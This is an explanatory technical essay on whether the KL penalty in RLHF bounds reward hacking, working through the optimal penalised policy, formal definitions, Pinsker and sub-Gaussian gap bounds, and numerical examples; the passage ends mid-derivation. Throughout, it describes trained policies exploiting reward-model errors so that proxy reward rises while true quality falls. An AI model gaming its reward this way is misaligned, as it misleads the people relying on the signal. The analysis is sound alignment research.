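# Does the KL-divergence constraint in RLHF formally guarantee against reward hacking under distributional shift?

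## What does the KL constraint do, and what would a guarantee against reward hacking say?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of their output. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which response they would pick, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. Because the predictions contain errors, a language model that trains hard against them can score highly while giving poor responses, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, most RLHF systems also penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. A guarantee against reward hacking could mean several things, and whether limiting drift provides one depends on which is meant.

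### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. The first produces a language model that can follow requests, called the reference policy, π0. A policy gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). In the second step, people compare responses and a reward model learns from their choices. In the third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards those that score well, which produces the trained policy, π.

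Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give a concrete case. They showed hired labelers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, asked which was better, and collected 64,832 comparisons. Write r̂(x, y) for the reward model's score. When a labeler picks y₁ over y₀, the reward model's loss is

−ln σ( r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₀) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The loss treats σ of the score difference as the probability of the labeler's choice, an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. Because the loss depends only on score differences, adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The absolute level of a score therefore carries no information, and any claim about how much reward a policy earns has to be about the difference between two policies.

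The score r̂ is the proxy reward, and the true reward, r*, is the quantity people want to be high. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the usual theoretical assumption that r* exists and takes values between 0 and 1. The reward error is e = r̂ − r*. Some of it comes from too little data or an imperfect fit, but some can come from the labelers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer on 60,000 human labels. Labelers then preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, although it mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. The researchers concluded that labelers had graded something other than the quality the researchers wanted, probably because checking for copied text is a quick way to check for accuracy. This kind of error occurs in ordinary responses,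 and more labels from the same people would not remove it.

### How KL divergence measures drift

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ].

The fraction, called the density ratio, is how many times more probable the response has become. KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over the trained policy's responses, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. When there are many prompts, the average is also taken over the training prompts.

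Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and training moves both to 0.5. The density ratio is 0.56 for A and 5 for B, so KL is 0.5·ln 0.56 + 0.5·ln 5 = −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. Moving all the probability to B would raise KL to ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the maximum for this prompt. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes 0.51 to 0.37, so KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, as Lambert points out, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance". RLHF uses the first order, which weights each response by its probability under the trained policy. KL is therefore large when the trained policy often gives a response that the reference policy rarely gives, and infinite when it gives one that the reference policy never gives.

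A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, can apply the penalty token by token. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues had a model write 24-token continuations with positive sentiment and aimed for a KL of 10 nats. That is only about 0.4 nats per token, but over the whole continuation it corresponds to a typical density ratio of exp(10), or about 22,000.

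### The penalty, the cap and the policy they lead to

The standard RLHF objective is to choose π so as to maximise

E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E_π denotes an average over the trained policy's responses and β, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of a nat. This problem has an exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues stated it in 2019, and Lambert spells out the algebra. Since KL is itself an average over π's responses, the objective for one prompt is a single average, E_π[ r̂ − β·ln(π/π0) ]. Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

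−β · E_π[ ln( π / (π0·exp(r̂/β)) ) ].

The denominator is almost a policy, except that its values do not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ_y π0·exp(r̂/β), makes it one:

π_β(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The objective can be written in terms of π_β as β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π_β, so π_β is the optimum, provided that Z is finite.

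In the example with two responses, suppose the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, and β is 0.455. Then exp(1/β) is 9, the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for B, and the optimal policy is the even split, which has a KL of 0.51 nats. Halving β squares the factor to 81. The optimal policy then gives B nine times in ten, and KL rises to 1.76 nats.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with π0 as the prior and exp(r̂/β) as the evidence. The interpretation is apt, but because r̂ = r* + e, the evidence is the product exp(r*/β)·exp(e/β), and the reward error e counts as much as the true reward r*. A response that scores well by mistake gets the same boost as one that scores equally well because it is good.

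Instead of penalising the KL divergence, one can cap it by maximising E_π[r̂] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ d, where d is the KL budget. The two problems have the same solutions. If KL(π_β‖π0) = d, then no policy within the budget has a higher expected proxy reward than π_β, since such a policy would also beat π_β on the penalised objective.

In practice they behave differently, because fixing β does not fix the KL. Doubling every score in the reward model has the same effect as halving β, which in the example more than triples the drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when KL was above a target and lowering it when KL was below. Their targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description.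 For summarization they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. When β is fixed, what a guarantee in terms of d implies for a run depends on the KL that the run reaches.

Training also may not reach π_β. On a task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their policies fell well short of it after two million sampled continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. A statement about every policy within the budget is therefore more useful than one about π_β alone, because it holds wherever the optimiser stops.

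### What the penalty was for

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits Jaques and colleagues, who worked on dialogue systems in 2019, with the idea of using a copy of the initial model to restrain training. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to reward models trained on comparisons and gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps some variety in the output. In their style tasks, where labelers judged only style, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. Most relevant here, it keeps the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues repeat this last reason, and the InstructGPT paper says the penalty is meant to mitigate over-optimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting the damage from reward errors as the penalty's main purpose.

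The reward model learned from responses like those of π0, so its errors on such responses should be small. The penalty keeps π close to π0, so the hope is that the errors on π's responses are small too. That conclusion requires an inequality that bounds the error in terms of the KL divergence, and none of the papers that introduced the penalty contains one. They offered the penalty as a sensible engineering measure, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it in 2026. The exceptions are mostly long runs of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where many developers have dropped it because the rewards are less prone to over-optimization.

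### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A pair of reward functions is hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected value of the first reward while lowering that of the second. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such switch exists.

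Harmless proxies of this sort arise because the robot has only a few options. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a small region in which every probability can move a little in any direction. The policies within a KL budget of π0 contain such a region whenever the budget is above zero and π0 gives every response some probability, so the theorem applies inside the budget too. This follows because expected reward is linear in the response probabilities. Unless r̂ is a rescaled copy of r*, or one of the two is constant, some small step away from π0 raises one expected reward and lowers the other, and a small enough step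 fits into any positive budget.

So no KL budget, however tight, makes an imperfect proxy unhackable in this sense. This is less serious than it sounds, because the definition counts reversals of any size. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimization. A KL budget is one way to limit optimization, so any useful guarantee has to be quantitative.

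A definition of reward hacking also has to specify a point of comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), argue that principled remedies for reward hacking are lacking because it is hard to define in a way that captures realistic cases. Their definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, first requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Hacking then means that the policy that is best for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The reference policy is the natural comparison for RLHF because the developer can always keep π0. Reward hacking will therefore mean that proxy reward rises and true reward falls from π0 to π. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical case in which true reward rises for a while during training and then drops. Under the definition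 used here, a run that has passed its peak but still has higher true reward than π0 has not hacked the reward, even though true reward fell as proxy reward rose between two stages of the run.

### Three promises a guarantee could make

A loss guarantee limits the harm. For every policy π with KL(π‖π0) ≤ d,

E_π0[r*] − E_π[r*] ≤ f(d).

The left side is the loss in true reward, and the guarantee is useful only if f is small. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting f(d) = 1 gives a guarantee that is correct for every budget but useless, because the loss can never exceed 1 anyway.

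A gap guarantee limits how misleading the proxy's progress can be. The gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward is at most g(d):

(E_π[r̂] − E_π0[r̂]) − (E_π[r*] − E_π0[r*]) ≤ g(d).

Since r̂ − r* is the reward error e, the left side is E_π[e] − E_π0[e], the increase in average error when π replaces π0. Attempts to prove something about KL usually start from this quantity because the error is the only reward term in it. A gap guarantee also implies a loss guarantee, because if the proxy reward has not fallen, the true reward cannot have fallen by more than g(d).

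Under a regret guarantee, the trained policy's true reward is at most h(d) below the highest true reward of any policy within the budget. Such a guarantee follows from a gap guarantee that holds in both directions. If proxy gain and true gain differ by at most g(d) for every policy within the budget, then the policy with the highest proxy reward has a true reward at most 2g(d) below the best, because the proxy can be off by up to g(d) on each of the two policies.

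A loss guarantee does not imply a regret guarantee. The earlier example shows why if we split response A in two, so that the prompt has three responses, and the reward model favours the wrong one.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward | Trained policy | Best policy for the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
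| C | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

With β at 0.455, the optimal policy for the proxy raises the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.50 and shrinks the other two in proportion. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.51 nats, as before. Expected true reward falls from 0.10 to 0.056, a loss of 0.044. True reward is never negative and the reference policy's expected true reward is only 0.10, so no policy could lose more than 0.10 here, whatever its KL. A reasonable guarantee on loss therefore holds. But a policy that favored B instead, at the same KL, would have brought true reward to 0.50. The trained policy falls short of that by 0.44, ten times what it lost. The gap is also large, because proxy reward rose by 0.40 while true reward fell by 0.044.

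The failure can occur without reward hacking. If C's true reward is 0.2 instead of 0, the trained policy earns 0.156 against the reference policy's 0.12, so there is no loss, but the best use of the same KL budget would have earned 0.51. A guarantee against loss is enough for a developer who worries only that RLHF might make the model worse, but it doesn't show whether the KL budget was used for anything people value.

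### The two shifts

All three promises concern true reward on responses that the reward model may never have seen, and training and deployment produce such responses in different ways. Training changes the policy's responses. Ziegler and colleagues noted that a policy very different from the initial one exposes the reward model to a "large distributional shift", because the reward model learned from the initial policy's samples but has to score the trained policy's. *Correlated Proxies* likewise observes that learned rewards often fail outside the behaviour they were trained on. This shift in responses is what KL(π‖π0) measures. As a second remedy, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human labels on the current policy's output and retraining the reward model. The fresh labels mattered for summarization but made little difference for the simpler style tasks.

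A deployed model may get different kinds of prompts from those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained models only on Reddit posts, then had them summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries were nearly as good as the human-written references, although that was a low bar, since labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. No limit on KL guaranteed this result. The KL reported for a training run is an average over the training prompts, and it can be small even when the divergence, or the reward error, is large on prompts that were rare in the training data.

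## When does a bound on KL divergence imply a bound on true-reward loss?

A KL constraint limits how much probability training can move between responses. To bound the loss in true reward, we also need a limit on how much that reward can change when probability moves. The bounds below differ mainly in what they assume about this second limit.

### When the true reward has a limited range

The total variation distance between two policies is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. For a single prompt it equals half the sum of |π(y|x) − π0(y|x)| over all responses. In the earlier example, where training takes A from 0.9 to 0.5 and B from 0.1 to 0.5, it is 0.4. Suppose true reward spans a range R, meaning that the best and worst responses to a prompt differ by at most R. Moving a share of probability then costs at most R times that share. Pinsker's inequality limits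 total variation to √(KL/2), so every policy within the budget satisfies

E_π0[r*] − E_π[r*] ≤ R·√(d/2).

If A has a true reward of 1 and B has 0, the loss in the example is 0.40, and the bound for a KL of 0.51 nats is also 0.51. The inequality holds for each prompt with its own KL. Because the square root is concave, it also holds for the average loss and average KL across prompts.

This guarantee on true-reward loss doesn't depend on the proxy, so it holds whether the reward model is good, useless or adversarial. To cover all these cases, the bound treats every shift of probability as if it went from the best response to the worst. For rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats over the whole response. At 0.5 nats the bound is 0.5, and at 2 nats it reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer rules anything out. The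 targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks would give 1.7 and 2.2. A sharper inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, limits total variation to √(1 − exp(−d)), which is always below 1. At 10 nats this limit is 0.99998, so the sharper version is no more useful in practice.

### When the reward error has a limited range

The same step works for the reward error e. If e spans a range M, then

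(E_π[r̂] − E_π0[r̂]) − (E_π[r*] − E_π0[r*]) ≤ M·√(d/2).

This is a gap guarantee, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, derives it in this form. It improves on the previous bound when the proxy is accurate enough for M to be smaller than R. M has to cover only the spread of errors within a prompt, since an offset common to all of a prompt's responses cancels. Moving the proxy gain to the other side gives a limit on the loss itself:

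E_π0[r*] − E_π[r*] ≤ M·√(d/2) − (E_π[r̂] − E_π0[r̂]).

A developer can estimate both the KL and the proxy gain during training, which leaves M as the only unknown.

Wahi's example with five responses shows how tight the bound can be. The proxy is nearly perfect on four of them, but it gives 0.90 to the most common response, whose true reward is 0. The last column shows the optimal policy for β = 0.2.

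| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.748 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

Expected proxy reward rises from 0.751 to 0.864 while expected true reward falls from 0.309 to 0.200, which is reward hacking at a KL divergence of only 0.22 nats. The error ranges from −0.05 to 0.90, so M is 0.95 and the bound on the gap is 0.32. The actual gap is 0.22. Subtracting the proxy gain of 0.11 from the bound limits the true-reward loss to 0.20, compared with an actual loss of 0.11. Reward hacking is possible at this small KL because the error occurs on a response that π0 already gives half the time.

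The bound limits how large the gap can be but predicts its actual size poorly. In another of Wahi's examples, π0 gives three worthless responses equal probability, and the proxy scores the second at 1. A policy 0.28 nats from π0 that favors the first response lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15, while a policy only 0.013 nats from π0 that slightly favors the second raises it to 0.40.

M is also hard to establish, because it is a worst case and accuracy on held-out comparisons is only an average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes how M can grow without limit while the reward model's training loss stays at its optimum. Suppose labelers compare answers that used a search tool only with one another, and direct answers only with one another. Adding 100 to the score of every answer that used the tool changes no score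 difference within either group, so the loss from the comparisons stays the same. But the trained policy can give either kind of answer, so the added 100 will make it search every time.

A known, finite M is also not enough to determine whether training will lead to reward hacking. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study automatic checkers that score every response 0 or 1 and sometimes accept wrong answers, so M is at most 1. They prove that regularization alone cannot guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without also losing correct ones.

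### When large errors are possible but improbable

Most reward models end in a linear layer that can output any real number. Mroueh (2024) therefore calls bounded rewards unrealistic in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, and assumes a condition on the tails of the reward distribution instead of a bounded range.

The inequality needed for this is already implicit in the derivation of π_β, which showed that no policy's penalized objective exceeds β·ln Z. Written out,

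E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π0) ≤ β·ln E_π0[exp(r̂/β)].

Nothing in that argument depends on r̂ being a reward, so any function can take its place as long as the average on the right is finite. In this general form it is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Put in the centered error, e − E_π0[e], and write λ for 1/β, since λ can now be any positive number and need not match the training penalty:

E_π[e] − E_π0[e] ≤ KL(π‖π0)/λ + (1/λ)·ln E_π0[ exp( λ(e − E_π0[e]) ) ].

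The last average is an exponential moment of the error. A quantity is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the logarithm of this average is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right side is then at most d/λ + λσ²/2. It is smallest at λ = √(2d)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and the result is

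E_π[e] − E_π0[e] ≤ √(2σ²d).

With σ = 0.1, a budget of 2 nats allows a gap of 0.2, and 10 nats allow 0.45. By Hoeffding's lemma, any quantity with range M is sub-Gaussian with σ = M/2. Substituting this for σ gives M·√(d/2), so Pinsker's bound is a special case. The general bound is better when most of the error lies well inside its range. It can't be tightened without further assumptions, because if e has a normal distribution under π0, the policy proportional to π0·exp(λe) has a gap of exactly √(2σ²d). σ² is at least the variance of e, and it can be far larger when the error is concentrated on rare responses.

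For somewhat heavier tails, such as exponential ones, the average is finite only for small λ. Mroueh covers this case with a sub-gamma condition, which adds a second parameter c and gives the bound √(2σ²d) + c·d. With σ = c = 0.1 and d = 10 nats, the bound rises from 0.45 to 1.45. If the average is infinite for every positive λ, as it is for heavy-tailed errors, the argument gives no bound. A lemma that Mroueh takes from the literature on concentration inequalities shows that the bound on the exponential moment is equivalent to the bound on the gap for all policies. A gap guarantee of the form √(2σ²d) at every budget therefore requires the upper tail of the error to be sub-Gaussian.

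### Whose tail, and under which policy

The gap bound depends on the upper tail of e under π0, which describes how often the reference policy gives responses that the proxy greatly overrates. Applying the same inequality to −r* bounds the loss by √(2σ²d), where σ now describes the lower tail of r* under π0, or how often π0 gives terrible responses. Like the first Pinsker bound, this loss bound holds for any proxy.

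A light tail for r̂ alone does not bound the loss of true reward. Mroueh's main results concern the proxy reward that training maximizes. They show that if r̂ is sub-Gaussian under π0, proxy gain can grow no faster than √KL, whatever the algorithm, but this does not limit how far true reward can fall. If r* is also sub-Gaussian under π0, then so is the error e = r̂ − r*, with a parameter at most the sum of the other two. A developer cannot verify the condition on r* from the distribution of reward-model scores alone.

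The bound does not depend on tails under the trained policy, which is convenient because that policy cannot be sampled before training. Mroueh also derives a version that does. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under π with parameter σ_π, then σ_π²·KL(π0‖π) can replace σ²·KL(π‖π0) when it is smaller. This helps little for the reward error, because it requires an assumption about how the error behaves on the trained policy's responses, which is what the guarantee was supposed to control.

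### From a penalty to a budget

All these bounds take d as given, whereas many runs fix β. Suppose r̂ lies between 0 and 1, and training starts at π0 and never lowers the penalized objective. At π0 the KL is zero, so the objective starts at E_π0[r̂]. If it ends no lower, then

β·KL(π‖π0) ≤ E_π[r̂] − E_π0[r̂] ≤ 1,

and KL is at most 1/β. For the exact optimum, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, state that KL grows at most in proportion to B/β when rewards lie between 0 and B, and they use the cap B to control how far the policy moves. The argument above doesn't need the optimum. It applies wherever training stops, and a developer can check its premise by comparing the final objective with the initial one.

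This limit on the KL divergence d is loose. With proxy scores between 0 and 1, it allows 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 33 at β = 0.03. The Pinsker bound is informative only below 2 nats, and 1/β falls below 2 only when β is above 0.5. For those values of β, the limit can be tightened. The proxy gain is at most √(d/2), so β·d ≤ √(d/2), which gives d ≤ 1/(2β²). At β = 1, this halves the limit from 1 nat to 0.5.

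Converting β into d and then d into a gap wastes information, though, because a policy that drifts far under a penalty must have earned a large proxy gain to pay for it. To use that, set λ = 1/β in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, this time with β as the actual training penalty. For a sub-Gaussian error, the gap is at most β·KL(π‖π0) + σ²/(2β). True gain is proxy gain minus the gap, so

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − β·KL(π‖π0)) − σ²/(2β).

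The bracketed term is the rise in the training objective. If the objective has not fallen, true reward has fallen by at most σ²/(2β), or M²/(8β) for an error with range M, regardless of the KL divergence. With β = 0.1 and an error always between −0.1 and 0.1 (M = 0.2), the loss is at most 0.05. The 10-nat budget would give a bound of 0.45, which is looser than the 0.2 that follows from M alone.

This is probably the best formal version of the intuition behind the penalty. The KL term makes the training objective a lower bound on true gain, up to a constant that depends on how light-tailed the error is. The constant grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1 and M = 1 it is 1.25, so the guarantee is again vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

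### Carrying a bound over from proxy to true reward

Mroueh also asks what a bound on proxy gain implies for true reward. Let π*_β be the policy that would be optimal if training used r* with the same penalty. The true gain of the proxy-optimal policy π_β then satisfies

true gain ≤ proxy gain − β·ln E_π*β[ exp( (e − E_π0[e])/β ) ].

The last term is a soft maximum of the error over the ideal policy's responses. It is close to their average error when β is large and approaches their largest error as β shrinks. Mroueh assumes this term is at least δ·KL(π*_β‖π0) for some positive δ, meaning the proxy overrates responses more and more as the ideal policy moves away from π0. Under that assumption, the true gain is at most √(2σ²·KL(π_β‖π0)) − δ·KL(π*_β‖π0). This bound can rise and then fall as the penalty weakens, which resembles measured true-reward curves, and Mroueh offers it as an explanation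 of them.

This bound limits how much true reward can improve, so it does not rule out a loss of any size. In the earlier example with three responses, where the proxy favors C and people want B, the soft maximum is zero and the upper bound is the full proxy gain of 0.40, but true reward fell by 0.044. The assumption about δ also already includes the growing overestimation, so it cannot explain where the overestimation comes from.

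A usable lower bound appears in the proof of a companion result about best-of-n sampling, a method that draws n responses from π0 and returns the one with the highest proxy score. If e always lies between −ε and ε, true gain and proxy gain differ by at most 2ε times the total variation between the best-of-n policy and π0. Mroueh limits that total variation to

(1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)),

and proves that best-of-n never lowers expected proxy reward. True reward can therefore fall by at most 2ε times this expression. At n = 4 it is 0.47, at n = 16 it is 0.78, and at n = 100 it is 0.95. With ε = 0.1, choosing the best of 16 can cost at most 0.16. The KL of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16, and Pinsker's inequality would have given 0.96 instead of 0.78. Knowing exactly how the policy arose buys a tighter bound than knowing only its KL.

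### An exact expression at the optimum

For the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the change in true reward has a formula. Take any policy and let w be its density ratio, π/π0. Averaging r* over π is the same as averaging w·r* over π0, and w itself averages to 1 under π0. The change in true reward is therefore E_π0[w·r*] − E_π0[w]·E_π0[r*], which is the covariance of r* and w. At the optimum, w is exp(r̂/β)/Z, and this gives the identity of Monteiro Paes and colleagues:

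E_πβ[r*] − E_π0[r*] = Cov_π0( r*, exp(r̂/β)/Z ).

In the example with three responses, the density ratio is 0.56 for A and B and 5 for C. Only B has any true reward, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.044, which is the loss found earlier.

The formula assumes nothing about the tails except that the averages exist. The optimal policy has lower true reward than π0 exactly when r* and exp(r̂/β) have negative covariance under π0. For large β, the exponential is nearly linear, so this covariance is close to Cov_π0(r*, r̂)/β. Optimizing a proxy that correlates positively with true reward on ordinary responses therefore improves true reward when β is large enough. As β shrinks, the exponential gives more weight to the responses with the highest proxy scores, and the correlation among the rest stops mattering.

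Everything on the right is an average over π0, so one can in principle estimate it before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the proxy gain this way on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. About 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, though small β required more. Estimating the change in true reward would also require true-reward labels for the sampled responses. If the responses that matter are too rare to appear in the sample, the estimate will miss their effect.

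Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give an identity for the proxy gain, which at the optimum equals β times the sum of KL(π_β‖π0) and KL(π0‖π_β). With two responses and β = 0.455, this gives 0.455 × (0.51 + 0.37) = 0.40, as expected. If r̂ is normally distributed under π0 with variance σ², the optimal policy has a KL of σ²/(2β²) and a gain of σ²/β, which is exactly √(2σ²·KL). Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they present their identity as disproving the older view that gain grows like √KL and describe the square-root bound as unachievable.

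Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared the theoretical limit with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, on the summarization and safety tasks. Both achieved substantially less proxy reward than the limit at every KL tested, even after an extensive search over training settings, while best-of-n came close to it. The covariance formula still holds for these PPO and GRPO runs with the actual density ratio, but one can no longer compute that ratio from r̂.

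### The cost of using the proxy instead of the true reward

The identity also leads to a kind of regret guarantee, comparing the policy that is optimal for the proxy with the one that would be optimal for r* at the same β. Their true rewards differ by the covariance of r* with the difference between the two density ratios. Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound that difference and obtain

|E_π*β[r*] − E_πβ[r*]| ≤ (W/β) · SD_π0(r*) · √(E_π0[e²]),

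where SD is the standard deviation and W is a ceiling on the density ratios of the optimal policies for r̂, for r* and for every mixture of the two rewards. What sets this bound apart is its error term, a root-mean-square error over π0's own responses. A developer could estimate that by having people grade a sample, whereas no sample can establish a worst case. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the bound to argue that averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking.

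The bound can be very loose because W can be very large. If both rewards lie between −B and B, the proof gives W ≤ exp(2B/β). Rewards between 0 and 1 can be shifted to give B = 1/2 without changing anything else, so W is at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that is about 22,000, and the factor W/β is about 220,000. Since the standard deviation of r* can be as large as 0.5, the root-mean-square error might have to be below 0.00001 for the bound to fall below 1. Even at β = 0.455, the example with three responses gives a bound of 2.7, while the actual difference is 0.44. For unbounded rewards, the proof offers W ≤ 1/π0(y|x) for the least likely response, which is far looser for text of any length. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the gap as governed by 1/β and the mean squared error, but the constant they prove can grow exponentially in 1/β.

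### What each bound needs

The table lists the conditions. Absolute continuity means that π gives only responses that π0 can also give. Wahi notes that language models with finite outputs give every permitted sequence nonzero probability, so the condition holds unless hard decoding rules exclude some sequences. It always holds for best-of-n and the exact optimum, because both only reweight π0's responses.

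| Result | Same prompts | What must hold for the policy | Absolute continuity | What must hold for the rewards | Small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ≤ R·√(d/2) | Yes | Known KL | Needed | r* spans at most R | Yes, below 2 nats |
| Gap ≤ M·√(d/2) | Yes | Known KL | Needed | e spans at most M | Yes, below 2 nats |
| Gap ≤ √(2σ²d) | Yes | Known KL | Needed | e sub-Gaussian under π0 | Yes, relative to 1/σ² |
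| Loss ≤ √(2σ²d) | Yes | Known KL | Needed | r* sub-Gaussian under π0 | Yes, relative to 1/σ² |
| KL ≤ 1/β | Yes | Objective no lower than at π0 | Needed | r̂ between 0 and 1 | No |
| Loss ≤ σ²/(2β) | Yes | Objective no lower than at π0 | Needed | e sub-Gaussian under π0 | No, but β must be large relative to σ² |
| Mroueh's ceiling on true gain | Yes, unless also optimal on the new ones | Exact optimum | Automatic | Finite exponential averages | No |
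| Mroueh's best-of-n bound | No, holds for each prompt | Best-of-n with known n | Automatic | e between −ε and ε | No |
| Covariance identity of Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Yes, unless also optimal on the new ones | Exact optimum | Automatic | Finite averages | No |
| Proxy gap of Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Yes, unless also optimal on the new ones | Exact optimum for both rewards | Automatic | r̂ and r* bounded, small average error | No, but β must not be small |

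## What if the reward is wrong only on responses the reference model rarely gives?

The bounds M·√(d/2) and √(2σ²d) allow for errors anywhere, including on responses that the reference policy π0 gives often. The KL penalty is used in the hope that serious errors occur only on responses that π0 rarely gives. In the most favorable version of that case, the proxy is exactly right except on a set of responses S, which π0 gives with probability p, and it overrates the responses in S by at most M. If the trained policy gives a response in S with probability q, its average error is at most M·q. The guarantee depends on how large q can become within a KL budget.

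### How far a KL budget can raise a small probability

Split the sum that defines KL into a part for S and a part for everything else. Within S, π(y|x) equals q times the probability of y given that the response is in S, and π0(y|x) equals p times the corresponding probability for the reference policy. Doing the same outside S gives

KL(π‖π0) = kl(q‖p) + q·KL_S + (1 − q)·KL_rest,

where

kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

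is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities q and p. KL_S compares how the two policies choose among the responses in S, and KL_rest does the same outside it. Neither can be negative, so every policy within the budget satisfies

kl(q‖p) ≤ d.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) explains as saying that transforming data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. Here, the transformation keeps only whether a response belongs to S. A policy reaches the limit exactly if it multiplies the probability of every response in S by one factor and of every other response by another. The result also holds across many prompts, with p, q and KL averaged over them.

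Solving kl(q‖p) = d for the largest possible q gives these values:

| Reference probability p | Largest q at d = 1 nat | Largest q at d = 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 22% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 76% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.3% | 39% |
| 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1.0% | 9.7% |

The KL constraint gives more protection when the region where the reward is wrong is rare under the reference model π0. If π0 reaches that region once in a million responses, a policy within 1 nat of π0 can reach it with probability q of at most 9.5%, whereas Pinsker's inequality alone would allow 71%. But 9.5% is still 95,000 times the original rate, and making the region another million times rarer lowers the limit only to 4.3%.

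An inequality that Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, use for a different problem shows why. The terms of kl(q‖p) that don't involve p add up to at least −ln 2, and the remaining term in 1 − p is never negative, so kl(q‖p) is at least q·ln(1/p) − ln 2. Therefore

q ≤ (d + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

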